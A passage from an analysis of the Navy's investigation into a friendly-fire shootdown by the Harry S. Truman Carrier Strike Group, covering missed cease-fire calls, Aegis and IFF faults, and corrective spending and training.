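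The finding on time and information has good support, at least for the second shot. The carrier group's legal adviser noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a missile. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. As with the radar aircraft's report on the F/A-18 in 2003, someone in the force had the correct identification, but it did not stop the shot.

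The finding is harder to accept for the first shot, since the same investigation found that the sailors on watch had been misled about their equipment. The captain could have known about the faults, and the investigators held that against him. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group as contributing factors, but leaves out the equipment.

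Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis weapon system and has begun 15 training initiatives. Its officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. Better software should make failures rarer, but a crew that cannot see when its IFF has failed will still take a missing reply as a sign that an aircraft is hostile.
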